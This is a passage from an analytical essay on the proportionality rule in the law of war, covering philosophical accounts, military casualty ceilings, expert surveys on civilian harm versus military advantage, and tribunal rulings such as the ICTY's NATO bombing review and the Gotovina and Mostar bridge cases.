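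Premises 1 and 2 are also open to doubt. An invader might occupy a province without killing anyone unless it meets resistance. Suppose the defenders could recapture a crossroads in an attack that would kill two civilians and save no lives. If only prevented deaths and injuries count, the attack is disproportionate, and so is nearly everything else the defenders might do to free the province. A supporter of the argument can accept that result or count the loss of self-government as a harm. The second option requires a rate of exchange between lives and self-government, so the comparison is no longer only between lives.

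In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, Hurka counts more than prevented deaths when he discusses whole wars. He thinks many benefits don't count toward proportionality, such as ending a recession or satisfying soldiers who are eager for combat. But once a state has a sufficient cause for war, he thinks some further aims add to the justification, such as disarming an aggressor or, in the Afghanistan war of 2001, improving the lives of women under the Taliban. He warns that the proportionality conditions don't yield a mechanical test, partly because different formulations have different implications even when everyone agrees on the facts. In the formulations he surveys, the just war theorist James Turner Johnson requires the total good of a war to exceed the total evil, while the philosopher Douglas Lackey would allow a war for a just cause unless it does a great deal more harm than good.

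When Australia and New Zealand ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, they declared that military advantage includes the security of the attacking forces. Some lawyers worry that this lets an army accept more civilian deaths to protect its soldiers. If a soldier's death counts for less than a civilian's, counting deaths isn't enough to compare harm with advantage, and someone must also decide how much less it counts.

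### When nobody can trace the later deaths

The lives-against-lives account works best when an attack saves lives directly. Killing a sniper who is firing at a patrol, for example, protects the patrol. But most attacks on bridges, radar stations and headquarters affect later deaths only through a long series of decisions by both armies.

Suppose an attack on a headquarters would kill 5 civilians and might shorten the war by a week, which would save 200 lives. If the chance of shortening the war is 10%, the attack prevents 20 expected deaths. If the chance is 3%, it prevents 6. If an attack must prevent at least twice as many deaths as it causes, the threshold is 10, so this attack passes at 10% and fails at 3%. To tell which chance is right, a planner would need to know how the enemy will respond. The outcome would not settle the matter either, because nobody observes the war in which the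 headquarters was left standing. On this account, the difficult part of the judgment is an estimate, and no later count can correct it the way a count could correct an estimate of how many people are in a building.

In some cases it is not even clear what to estimate. McMahan once thought it might be enough to compare an act with what would happen if the agent did nothing, but Ben Bronner's work on cases where several causes compete has convinced him that no general formula is likely to identify the right comparison. For example, an enemy can bring up supplies over either of two bridges, so destroying both would prevent 30 deaths and destroying only one would prevent none. The strike on the northern bridge prevents 30 deaths if the southern bridge is going to fall anyway, and none if it isn't. Crediting each strike with 30 would count 60 prevented deaths, when the two strikes together prevent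 only 30.

The law can handle the case of the bridges by treating the two strikes as one attack, but it can't do the same for a year-long campaign of hundreds of strikes. So the common measure is available in principle for many attacks that a commander still has no way to compare. In practice he would rely on roughly the kind of military judgment the lawyers started with, such as "this headquarters matters more than that one".

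### Comparing without a unit

Some armies use a matrix that grades both civilian harm and military advantage as low, medium or high. An attack with low advantage and high harm is immediately classed as excessive, and some other combinations go to a higher commander. The matrix has no common unit for harm and advantage, and doesn't need one to classify the extreme combinations. However, it doesn't determine whether the attacks referred to a higher commander, which are presumably the hard cases, are excessive.

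Even the civilian side lacks a complete scale. The Quebec experts agreed that a life is worth more than property, and one suggested that any commander who could spare 10 civilians by destroying 30 shops would do so. But they disagreed on whether property damage could ever be serious enough to outweigh a single life. One expert thought it could, while another rejected the idea even for cultural treasures. An expert who can't compare two attacks may therefore be having trouble weighing damage to a church against harm to a family, before even considering military advantage.

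According to Gisel, the experts found that comparing harm with advantage is not at all intuitive at first but becomes more natural with training on scenarios. Officers who train together develop common standards and a shared sense of the outer limits, which suggests that an army can create something like an exchange rate between harm and advantage among its own officers. However, other experts had received radically different answers to the same scenario from different militaries, so agreement within one army may show only that its officers had the same training.

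After the Gaza war of 2008–2009, Michael Walzer and Avishai Margalit proposed constraining such judgments with the rule that a commander should fight as if the civilians in danger were his own. In their example, which Sloane (2014) describes in *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, Hezbollah captures Manara, an Israeli kibbutz near the Lebanese border, and uses civilians there as shields. These civilians may be Israeli citizens, friendly foreign volunteers, foreign protesters who oppose Israel's policies, or villagers brought in from southern Lebanon. Walzer and Margalit argue that the risk Israel would accept for its own citizens is the moral limit in the other three cases.

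Sloane has three objections. First, the standard varies too much from one army to another. North Korea's leaders might accept terrible risks to their own people, but that can't entitle them to impose the same risks on others. Second, the standard conflicts with the widespread belief that states may show some partiality to their own citizens, which Sloane supports with Hurka's comparison of the state to a father who saves his daughter rather than several strangers. Third, no army has ever fought this way. NATO kept its ground troops out of the war over Kosovo, and Sloane can hardly imagine it approving the same air campaign if the civilians underneath had been American or western European.

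The first objection does the most damage to the thesis as a common measure. Treating all civilians alike settles how to weigh lives against other lives, but the rate between lives and military advantage is still whatever the attacker accepts. The other two objections are weaker. Several of the Quebec experts held that, legally, a civilian life weighs the same whether the person belongs to the attacker's side, the enemy's or neither, which is hard to reconcile with partiality. State practice is evidence of what states accept as law, but all states can fall short of a moral standard. Sloane himself allows that the thesis may serve as a "reality check". A commander who approves a strike he would have refused if his own citizens were in the building should at least explain the difference.

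A narrower proposal would give more weight to the deaths of children. Its supporters point out that the Geneva Conventions give children special protection in other settings, and that many soldiers already hesitate more when children are present. The Quebec experts had noticed the same instinct but feared that a legal hierarchy would make some lives count for less. Supporters reply that extra protection for children takes nothing away from adults. That is true when a commander is deciding whether to attack, but not when he must choose between two targets of equal value, one of which endangers three adults and the other two children. If all lives count equally, he attacks the second target. If each child counts as two adults, he attacks the first, and three adults die. The proposal also puts children and adults on one scale without providing a way to compare either with military advantage.

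### Constitutional courts have the same argument

Courts that protect constitutional rights often ask whether a law restricts a right too much for the good it does. In Canada, as McMahan explains, a law that restricts a right must have a pressing objective, be rationally connected to that objective, impair the right as little as possible, and do no more harm than good. Only the last condition requires weighing, and some legal scholars have called it redundant. McMahan and Hurka think these scholars repeat the confusion between necessity and proportionality.

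Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave the best-known objection in 1988, in a case about a state law that burdened interstate commerce. He compared such balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". The German legal theorist Robert Alexy has gone furthest in the other direction, with a formula for the weight of one principle relative to another:

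weight = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

I is how seriously the decision would interfere with each principle, W is the principle's weight in the abstract, and R is how reliable the factual assumptions are. Interference counts as 1 if it is light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. Reliability is 1, ½ or ¼. A result above 1 favours the first principle, and a result of 1 is a stalemate.

If the abstract weights are equal, a serious interference that rests on half-reliable assumptions scores 4 × ½ = 2, which ties with a moderate interference that is certain. If the three grades had been 1, 2 and 3, it would have scored 1.5 and lost. The order of the grades is the same either way, so the verdict depends on the spacing between them, which is a choice. The formula also moves Scalia's problem to an earlier step, because a judge who calls both a loss of privacy and a threat to security "serious" must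 already have compared them somehow. Alexy answers that judges grade both from the point of view of the constitution. His answer is more plausible for a court than for a commander, since two armies at war share no constitution.

Virgílio Afonso da Silva, a Brazilian constitutional theorist, argued in 2011 that the lack of a common scale doesn't prevent comparison, especially when a decision affects one principle slightly and another gravely. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott accepts that judges sometimes have to decide between incommensurables, but he thinks this can be consistent with the rule of law, because a community may need someone to settle a dispute that reasons alone don't settle. The decision then gets its authority from the court's role. A commander has a role too, but courts publish their reasons and other judges can correct them. Armies mostly keep their targeting records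 secret, and the Quebec experts were split on whether states should release them even after a war.

### What a casualty ceiling measures

Armies set numerical thresholds for civilian harm, which might seem odd if harm and military advantage had no exchange rate. The United States has used non-combatant casualty cut-off values to determine which strikes need higher approval, and these values differed between Iraq in 2003 and Afghanistan in 2009. *The New York Times* reported in July 2003 that air commanders in Iraq had needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all received approval.

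After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military let mid-level commanders order strikes that each put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule*, a commentary on the legal news site JURIST. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that senior commanders had sometimes approved strikes on Hamas leaders that each endangered more than 100 civilians. It also reported that in November 2023 the military halved the 20-civilian limit for strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat.

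The American number doesn't look like an exchange rate between civilian deaths and military advantage. It was the same for a minor depot and a major headquarters, and exceeding it only changed who made the decision. Gisel reports that in some coalitions, when one state's rules required higher approval, another state without such rules flew the mission instead. The expected deaths and the advantage were presumably much the same whichever state flew it, so the number was part of the military's approval procedure.

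The Israeli figures are harder to classify. They reportedly rose with the importance of the target, as an exchange rate would. A ceiling can also turn into a rate if officers treat every strike below it as already justified. A limit of 20 then means that any fighter is worth up to 20 civilians. But the change in November suggests that the figures were not an exchange rate. The *Times* linked it to a global outcry and a wish to save ammunition, and neither changes how many civilian lives a low-ranking fighter's death can justify. One could reply that the war had changed and killing such fighters now brought less advantage. According to JURIST, a generally applicable quota is impossible.

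Ratios over a whole campaign are even weaker evidence of the trade-offs commanders accepted. In December 2023 an Israeli military spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, called a ratio of two civilians killed for every Hamas fighter "tremendously positive". Suppose each of ten strikes kills one fighter, nine kill no civilians and the tenth kills 20. The overall ratio is two to one, although no commander accepted two civilian deaths for one fighter.

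A commander's decisions about individual strikes are somewhat more informative than a general ceiling on expected civilian deaths. If he takes the law seriously and approves a strike with 15 expected deaths, he thinks the advantage can justify at least 15. If he rejects the same strike at 25 because the harm would be excessive, his limit for that target is between 15 and 25. A ceiling of 20 gives neither bound, because it applies before anyone has weighed the particular attack.

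## How far experts agree when asked to weigh

To study how people weigh harm against advantage, researchers described the same attack to several hundred experts and asked how much civilian harm would be excessive. The experts mostly considered the right facts but disagreed on the limit.

### The same attack, different limits

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) asked legal and moral experts, military officers and lay people how much collateral damage to civilians would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 US citizens, according to *Study Reveals*, an article from the Israel Democracy Institute, the Jerusalem research centre behind the study.

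The researchers used three criteria for a reliable judgment: experts should give similar answers (convergence), change their answers with the facts that matter (sensitivity), and resist biases (robustness). Unlike lay people, experts and officers did well on sensitivity and understood the principle of proportionality in the abstract, but neither group reached reasonable convergence.

Experts can respond to the facts of an attack much more easily than they can agree on a limit. They can rank attack A above attack C in the earlier example without an exchange rate, but to agree on how many deaths a target justifies, they would have to apply roughly the same rate. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, calls this missing rate a "coefficient" that would convert a target's military value into a number of permitted deaths. His team had hoped the experts would supply it.

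Averaging many experts' answers can find the correct rate if their errors are independent and scatter around the right value. However, answers differed considerably between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers. Averaging can't remove an error that a whole group shares, so the result would depend on how many people from each country took part.

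*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical follow-up, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which concerns a person's character. The legal scholar Amichai Cohen would focus instead on how an army reaches its decision and how it investigates the harm afterwards. I think the doubt is somewhat overstated if it rests only on disagreement about exact numbers.

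If one expert would accept at most 10 deaths for a target and another would accept at most 40, they still agree that 5 would not be excessive and that 60 would be.

### Facts and politics

An earlier experiment measured how much the facts of a case affect experts' verdicts, and how much their politics do. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, recruited 331 Israeli legal experts, about half of them master's students in law and half practising professionals. Each read one of 16 descriptions of a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza and judged whether it was proportionate. The descriptions combined four versions of the goal with four versions of the threat to people's rights, and each version added one change to the version before it:

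| Change in the description | Change in the chance of a "proportional" verdict |
|---|---|
| The goal is to prevent an attack, not to punish one | +20.0 points |
| The attack to be prevented would be severe | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| The targets are senior | +7.6 points (not significant) |
| Capturing the targets is not feasible | +13.6 points (marginally significant) |
| The targets' car is outside the urban area | +23.7 points |
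| The targets are on a motorcycle, not in a car | +1.9 points (not significant) |

The experts responded to the risk to bystanders but showed no detectable response to the severity of the attack the plan would prevent. This is odd because the harm prevented is a large part of the military advantage. The researchers suggest that the wording or the sample size may explain the result.

Politics made a bigger difference than any of these changes. Among experts who placed themselves on the right of Israeli politics ("hawks"), the average chance of a "proportional" verdict was 90.9%. It was 78.1% in the centre and 52.1% among "doves" on the left. The researchers assigned the facts at random but could not assign political views, so the political difference is only a correlation. They found no sign that hawks and doves responded differently to the facts. The two groups seem to start from different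 points and adjust by similar amounts, as they would if they traded harm against advantage at the same rate but set different thresholds for excessive harm. But each expert judged a single plan, and only about 20 experts saw each description, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in that rate.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues take the uniform response to the facts as a sign that incommensurability is a less serious problem in practice than critics expected. The response is evidence against the idea that experts can't take both values into account at all. But it provides little evidence about whether some options are unranked, because someone who accepts a range of exchange rates between the two values would also approve more readily when fewer bystanders are at risk.

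The researchers call political preferences "legally irrelevant" and so treat their influence as a bias. On the permissible-orderings account, a hawk and a dove could each be using an admissible exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage, and politics would explain which rate each picked. Which reading is right depends on whether the law permits both rates, which the experiment can't show.

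### Can a questionnaire test a commander's judgment?

In *Surveying Proportionality*, a post on the legal forum Just Security, the American law professors Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen reject the method of two public surveys. The surveys described a target and a number of civilian casualties and asked whether the attack was proportionate. First, the professors argue, a real decision also depends on the enemy's situation, the available weapons, the movements of civilians and much else, so the only reasonable answer is "I need more information." Second, the surveys encourage people to judge an attack by its results, whereas the legal test is what the commander expected. Third, they replace the judgment of a reasonable military commander with that of people who have little or no experience of military operations.

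Jenina Dill, who was circulating one of the surveys, replied in Just Security's *“Proportionate” Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*. She had left out the tactical context on purpose, because answers to a detailed scenario would partly reflect how people interpreted the details. She wanted to isolate the decision about how much loss of life a military gain can justify, which she does not regard as a technical military decision. She also concedes that her survey asks about results, and explains that she wanted to know how civilians judge harm that has already happened.

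Dill's aim is sound, but leaving a fact out doesn't give everyone the same estimate, because respondents may fill the gap themselves. *What I don't know can hurt you* (2024) reports five studies in which 2,204 participants considered a bombing that would kill a bystander as a side effect. Participants found the death more acceptable when the bystander was unidentified. A better scenario would state the expected deaths, who the victims would be and what the attack should achieve, all as the commander would see them before the attack. That would answer the second objection and much of the first.

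*Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* (2026) gives the third objection some support, although its case is not about proportionality. Participants imagined commanding a deployed unit and had to decide whether to open their camp to civilians fleeing shelling. Civilian participants were about equally divided, while about 80% of military participants refused entry. So a military background may well change the verdict, but it doesn't guarantee agreement about proportionality, since the officers in the study by De Wijze and colleagues did not converge either.

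### Consistent people who disagree with each other

People who disagree with one another may each have a firm ranking of their own. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, looked for such rankings among 1,745 lay people. In their story, a country is certain to win a war and can end it by fighting the enemy's army, by bombing the enemy's civilians, or by a mixture of the two. In one version, fighting alone would kill 6 million soldiers, and every four civilians sacrificed would save about six soldiers. Participants chose the outcome that felt morally right in 21 scenarios with different numbers. (The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so this is a test of how people trade lives and not of the proportionality rule.)

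The researchers then counted contradictions, where one of a participant's choices implied that outcome X was more right than Y and a later choice implied the reverse. Simulated participants who answered at random made a median of 61 contradictions. Between 71% and 78% of the real participants made none, depending on the version of the story. Yet the real participants had very different views. Some always spared every civilian, some always minimised total deaths, and 71% chose a compromise at least once.

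When neither the soldiers nor the civilians had wanted the war, the average answers fitted a formula that is approximately

rightness = √(0.61 × c) + √(0.39 × s)

where c and s are the numbers of civilians and soldiers who survive. If the two numbers are equal, saving one more civilian counts as much as saving about 1.25 soldiers. If four times as many soldiers as civilians survive, it counts as much as saving 2.5. The formula therefore has no fixed exchange rate, but it still ranks every pair of outcomes. It describes an average, though, and many participants would have rejected its recommendations.

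Every scenario required a choice, so participants could not report that two outcomes were unranked. Participants who picked a new exchange rate at random each time would often have contradicted themselves, and the results are evidence against their having done so. But a participant who found the outcomes impossible to rank could have stayed consistent by following a habit, such as always choosing the option closest to the middle.

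Military cadets' answers were less stable when they received advice. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, gave 62 US cadets a version of the same dilemma with five options. The cadets had already worked with a human or robot adviser for three months. At first, 61% chose a compromise. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 cadets changed their answers. When the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, 28 of those 30 changed again. Human and robot advisers had about the same influence.

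The advice contained no new facts about the war, so the cadets who moved twice probably didn't have a firm ranking. They may have found several options permissible, or been unsure and treated the adviser's opinion as evidence. Some may have just deferred. About half of the cadets did not move after the first recommendation, which suggests that one group can include people with and without firm rankings.

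### A survey that could tell the difference

Suppose 100 experts must choose between attacks A and B, and they split evenly. Perhaps half of them use an exchange rate of 2.2 deaths per point of advantage and the other half use 3.5, so each expert has a firm ranking. Or perhaps all 100 accept any rate from 2.2 to 3.2, consider the attacks unranked, and pick one only because the form requires it. Both cases produce the same totals and the same pooled labels for training a reward model. Even a unanimous vote could be misleading if all the experts consider the attacks unranked but share a habit of picking the one with fewer deaths.

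Asking for the largest acceptable number of deaths has the same weakness, because an expert who accepts a range of rates must write down one number. Researchers could fix this simply by asking for two numbers, the highest number of deaths that would clearly not be excessive and the lowest that clearly would be. If one expert answers 10 and 16, and another answers 30 and 45, the gap between each expert's two numbers shows the range that expert leaves open, and the distance between the two ranges shows how much the experts disagree.

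For pairs of attacks, a researcher could use the small-improvement test. Experts would see the same estimates and could answer that one attack is better, that the two are equally good, or that they can't rank them. They would compare A with B, then A+ with B, and A with B+, where each plus sign means one fewer expected death. Four kinds of expert would answer as follows:

| Expert's exchange rate | A against B | A+ against B | A against B+ |
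|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | A is better | A+ is better | A is better |
| 3.5 | B is better | B is better | B+ is better |
| 8/3 (about 2.67) | Equally good | A+ is better | B+ is better |
| Anything from 2.2 to 3.2 | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |

The researcher can then make the improvements larger until the expert ranks the pair. The expert in the last row would put A ahead once its expected deaths fell from 4 to 2, and B ahead once its expected deaths fell from 12 to 10. These two turning points show how large an improvement the expert needs before ranking the pair. The researcher can find them without scoring military advantage, because only the number of deaths changes. Experts with similar turning points agree that the pair is unranked, but they disagree if some put A ahead where others put B ahead.

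The researcher should mix the comparisons with other questions, since experts who see all the versions in a row may try to look consistent. The survey also needs some easy pairs. An expert who can't rank A+ against A has probably overlooked the difference, and one who declines to rank A against C may be using "I can't rank these" to avoid the work. Even with these checks, the researcher could not tell from the turning points why an expert leaves a pair unranked, and would still need to ask the follow-up question about a colleague who ranks it.

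### Refusing to trade

An expert may also decline to rank two attacks because making the trade seems wrong. Psychologists call a value "sacred" if people treat it as having an infinite or transcendental meaning that "prohibits comparisons, trade-offs, or other exchanges" (*Omission and Compromise*). The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a choice between a sacred value and an ordinary one, such as money, a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two sacred values a tragic trade-off. Proportionality can look like either. "Is this crossroads worth four civilians?" sounds like a taboo trade-off, but if taking the crossroads would save 12 soldiers, the decision also sets lives against lives, as in a tragic trade-off.

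People who refuse to trade one value for another can still rank their options. In the study by Guzmán and colleagues, a participant who spared every civilian in all 21 scenarios refused to trade civilians for soldiers at any rate, yet had a perfectly consistent ranking. The refusal may also have limits. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* describes moral obligations as thresholds that must be met before trading a value against others may be acceptable. An officer might similarly refuse to consider any attack that would destroy a full hospital, yet be willing to weigh broken windows against military advantage.

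Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, think that people lack a common currency of value even for everyday choices. In their example, a university must choose between a candidate with a stronger research record and one with better teaching ratings. They argue that no general scale of academic quality connects the two, so selectors who consider only this pair must decide on either research or teaching. People's choices will then depend on which value the situation brings to mind, so their choices will be inconsistent. That would explain why some cadets changed their answers twice, since each recommendation drew attention to a different value.

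The consistency that Guzmán and colleagues found is evidence on the other side, but their participants compared lives with lives and were asked only what felt morally right. Walasek and Brown explicitly leave aside taboo trade-offs and goods such as human dignity. Neither study therefore tests whether people have a stable way to trade civilian lives against a bridge or a radar station.

A researcher could test whether experts who decline to weigh the two sides are unwilling or unable to do so by changing only the wording of the question. The researcher would tell every expert that the attack is expected to kill four civilians and that taking the crossroads should save 12 soldiers, then ask half of them whether taking the crossroads justifies the civilian deaths and the other half whether saving the soldiers does. If far fewer experts decline the second question, many of those who declined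 the first were probably objecting to how it described the trade.

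## How courts and tribunals have reviewed proportionality decisions

Judges and prosecutors have rarely compared civilian harm with military advantage in a real attack. They have mostly decided cases on other grounds, such as what the commander knew, how the army checked its target, or whether the charge fitted the facts. Court decisions therefore provide few labels for a reward model, even though a court, unlike an expert answering a survey, has to reach a verdict.

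### The committee on NATO's bombing

NATO bombed Yugoslavia from March to June 1999, during the conflict over Kosovo. Its aircraft flew 10,484 strike sorties, and the bombing killed about 500 civilians. The prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia, asked a committee whether to investigate the bombing. The committee worked only from documents, most of them public, and reported in 2000.

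The committee had no doubt that the proportionality rule existed, but it thought several questions about the rule were still open: what relative values to give military advantage and civilian harm, what to count on each side, over what time and area to count it, and how much danger a commander must accept for his own troops. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same relative values. It also expected commanders with different training, combat experience and national histories to disagree in close cases. It left the weighing to the "reasonable military commander". This standard excludes the lawyer's values, but it doesn't settle which relative values to use, because the committee expected commanders to disagree too.

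The committee picked out five incidents as the most problematic, and four of them raised no real question of weighing:

- At the Grdelica gorge, a bomb aimed at a railway bridge hit a passenger train and killed at least ten people.
- Near Djakovica, pilots mistook refugees' vehicles for a military convoy and killed 70 to 75 people.
- In Belgrade, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy, which an intelligence officer had confused with a military procurement office, and killed three people.
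- At Korisa, as many as 87 civilians died near what NATO described as a military camp. NATO said it hadn't known they were there.

In these cases the committee asked what the attackers knew and whether they had been reckless. Its members disagreed about the second bomb at Grdelica, which the crew launched after the first had hit the train, but they agreed not to recommend an investigation.

In the remaining incident, NATO deliberately bombed the Serbian state television station in Belgrade, killing between 10 and 17 people. The committee doubted that broadcasting propaganda was enough to make the station a lawful target, but accepted that it might be one if it belonged to the military communications network. NATO knew that the strike would interrupt broadcasts only briefly, and broadcasting reportedly resumed within hours, so the strike alone seems to have brought little advantage. But the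 committee treated it as part of a larger attack on relay towers, control buildings and power stations, and concluded that the civilian casualties were "unfortunately high but do not appear to be clearly disproportionate".

It didn't say how many deaths would have been too many. It also described the military value of the other targets at some length but didn't add up the civilian harm from attacking them, so the wider scope favoured NATO.

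The committee recommended against investigating any of the incidents. It said that in every case either the law was not clear enough or investigators were unlikely to find enough evidence. According to Amnesty International, the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, told the UN Security Council on 2 June 2000 that she accepted this advice.

### Sarajevo, Knin and Mostar

Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years. Prosecutors charged him with a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians, not with disproportionate attacks, and the ICTY convicted him in 2003. According to the ICTY's summary of the judgment, a majority of the judges found that prosecutors had proven 18 of the 26 listed sniping incidents and all five listed shelling incidents.

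The judges still had to explain the proportionality rule, because they regarded disproportionate attacks as one type of indiscriminate attack. Their test appears in *A. Trial Chamber, Judgement and Opinion*, the ICRC's extract from the judgment. The test is whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This person doesn't have to be a commander. The judges added that some apparently disproportionate attacks may support the inference that civilians were the real target, which would be a different crime.

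The judges applied the rule to one of the shellings. On 1 June 1993, two shells hit a crowd of about 200 people watching a football match in the Sarajevo suburb of Dobrinja. The spectators included soldiers and many children. The judges held that even if the gunners had known about the match and aimed at the soldiers, the attack would clearly have been excessive.

In the case of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general, much depended on a 200-metre standard that had no evidence behind it. In August 1995 his forces shelled Knin and other towns during Operation Storm, in which Croatia retook the Krajina region from rebel Serbs. According to the ICTY's *Judgement Summary for Gotovina et al* (2011), the trial judges compared the places where shells had landed with the locations of possible military targets. They concluded that Croatian forces had treated the towns themselves as targets, and convicted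 him. In the comparison, they counted a shell that landed within 200 metres of a military target as aimed at that target, and one that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack.

In 2012, the ICTY's appeal judges rejected this 200-metre standard because none of the evidence supported that distance. A Dutch artillery expert had said that the point of impact of shells fired from 14.5 kilometres could vary by up to 55 metres because of the gun and by another 18 to 60 metres for each external factor, such as wind. But the Croatian weapons were 18 to 27 kilometres from Knin. Croatia's own artillery chief in the area put the error of one type of gun at 70 to 75 metres, while a former UN chief of staff in Knin considered a first shot acceptable if it landed within 400 metres of its target. The trial judges had also applied the 200-metre standard to all four towns, although the firing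 distances differed by as much as eight kilometres.

Three of the five appeal judges concluded that without the 200-metre standard nobody could prove the shelling unlawful, and they acquitted Gotovina. Judges Carmel Agius and Fausto Pocar dissented. Agius complained that the majority took an "overly compartmentalised and narrow view" of the evidence, the news organisation IWPR reported. Twelve military experts who sided with Gotovina had argued that only 4% of the shells missed military targets even by the 200-metre standard, according to the SENSE Center, which documents the tribunal's work. The 4% is hard to interpret because the trial judges knew the exact point of impact for only a small number of the shells that fell on Knin.

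This dispute was about what the gunners aimed at. The trial judges weighed harm against advantage only when they considered the shelling of places where Milan Martić, the Krajina Serb president, might have been, including his apartment in central Knin. They accepted that he was a lawful target but found the risk to civilians "excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage", as quoted by the SENSE Center. The appeal judges didn't decide whether this finding was right, but they gave it little weight because the trial judges had made no concrete assessment of the advantage and no findings about the resulting damage or casualties. Asking for an assessment of the advantage is fair, because the judges had to compare it with the harm. Asking for findings about actual casualties is harder to justify, because the rule concerns expected harm.

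Proportionality was important at trial in the Mostar bridge case but was no longer a factor on appeal. In November 1993 a Bosnian Croat tank fired at the town's sixteenth-century Old Bridge all day. The Bosnian army used the bridge to supply its front line, and civilians in a Muslim enclave depended on it for food and medicine. *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Prlić et al*, Tribess's teaching case for the ICRC, collects the judges' conflicting opinions. The trial majority held in 2013 that the bridge was a military target but that destroying it caused disproportionate harm, because it isolated the enclave and had a serious psychological effect on the Muslim population. They classified the attack as wanton destruction not justified by military necessity.

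Judge Jean-Claude Antonetti, who presided at the trial, couldn't see how proportionality applied. If the bridge was a military objective, he wrote, it had to be destroyed, and "there is no such thing as proportionate destruction". This misunderstands the rule, which limits the expected civilian harm relative to the anticipated military advantage, not how much of the bridge may be destroyed.

In 2017 the appeal judges reversed the trial finding for a different reason. The crime required the destruction of property without military necessity, but the bridge was a military target and the trial judges had not found that any other property was destroyed with it. Pocar, dissenting again, objected that a disproportionate attack is unlawful, so military necessity can't justify it. The majority did not say that the trial judges had weighed harm and advantage wrongly. It could also have asked whether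 isolation and fear count as harm under the rule, since the treaty lists neither. Hunger and untreated illness would lead to deaths, but the trial finding did not rest on an estimate of how many.

### Targeted killing and the Kunduz airstrike

Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the policy of targeted killings as a whole in December 2006. Aharon Barak, who wrote the main opinion, held that international law neither always permits nor always forbids killing a suspected militant. The army must have well-founded information about the person, arrest him instead if it reasonably can, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians nearby, and investigate thoroughly and independently afterwards. Barak illustrated proportionality with a sniper who is shooting from his porch. Shooting back is proportionate even if it harms a neighbour, but bombing the building and harming scores of residents and passers-by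 is not. He acknowledged that the hard cases lie between these extremes, and the court didn't decide any.

An Israeli commission later examined one such killing, that of the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh. In July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-tonne bomb on a house in Gaza to kill him, and at least 13 civilians died. The commission concluded in 2011 that the harm was disproportionate in hindsight. But it blamed faulty intelligence, since those who approved the strike had not expected so many civilians to be there, and it found no grounds for criminal charges.

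The Kunduz case also depended on what a commander believed. In northern Afghanistan on the night of 4 September 2009, the German colonel Georg Klein ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that had become stuck on a sandbank after the Taliban hijacked them. The strike killed dozens of people, possibly more than 100, many of them civilians who had come to collect fuel. An informant had repeatedly assured Klein's staff that only insurgents were present.

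Germany's federal prosecutor dropped the criminal investigation in April 2010. German law makes a disproportionate attack a crime only if the attacker is certain that it will cause excessive harm, and Klein had expected no civilian deaths. The prosecutor argued that even if Klein had expected several dozen, the harm would not have been out of proportion to destroying the tankers and killing Taliban fighters, including commanders. He also reasoned that harm and advantage are too different to compare using general criteria, so only an obvious excess could count as a violation. The ICTY committee had started from much the same observation about how different the two are.

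Relatives of the dead sued for damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected their claims in 2016, holding that the country's state liability law did not cover military operations abroad. It added that Klein had not breached his duties in any case, because he had used the information sources available to him. Abdul Hanan, who had lost two sons, took his complaint about the criminal investigation to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2021 that court found that Germany had investigated adequately. It did not rule on whether the strike was proportionate.

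### "Clearly excessive"

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage anticipated. The words "clearly" and "overall" do not appear in Additional Protocol I's version of the rule. "Overall" lets a court consider advantages beyond the immediate strike. The ICTY committee read "clearly" as limiting criminal responsibility to cases where the excess was obvious. An attack can therefore violate the law of war without being a crime under the statute.

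The crime also has an unusual mental element. The Elements of Crimes, an official supplement to the statute, generally doesn't require defendants to have made the value judgment in a crime's definition. For example, a defendant can be guilty of inflicting "severe" pain without having thought of it as severe. Disproportionate attacks are an exception, because the attacker must himself have judged the harm to be clearly excessive. Taken literally, this rule protects a commander who never thought about proportionality, although a court could refuse to believe that he missed an obvious excess.

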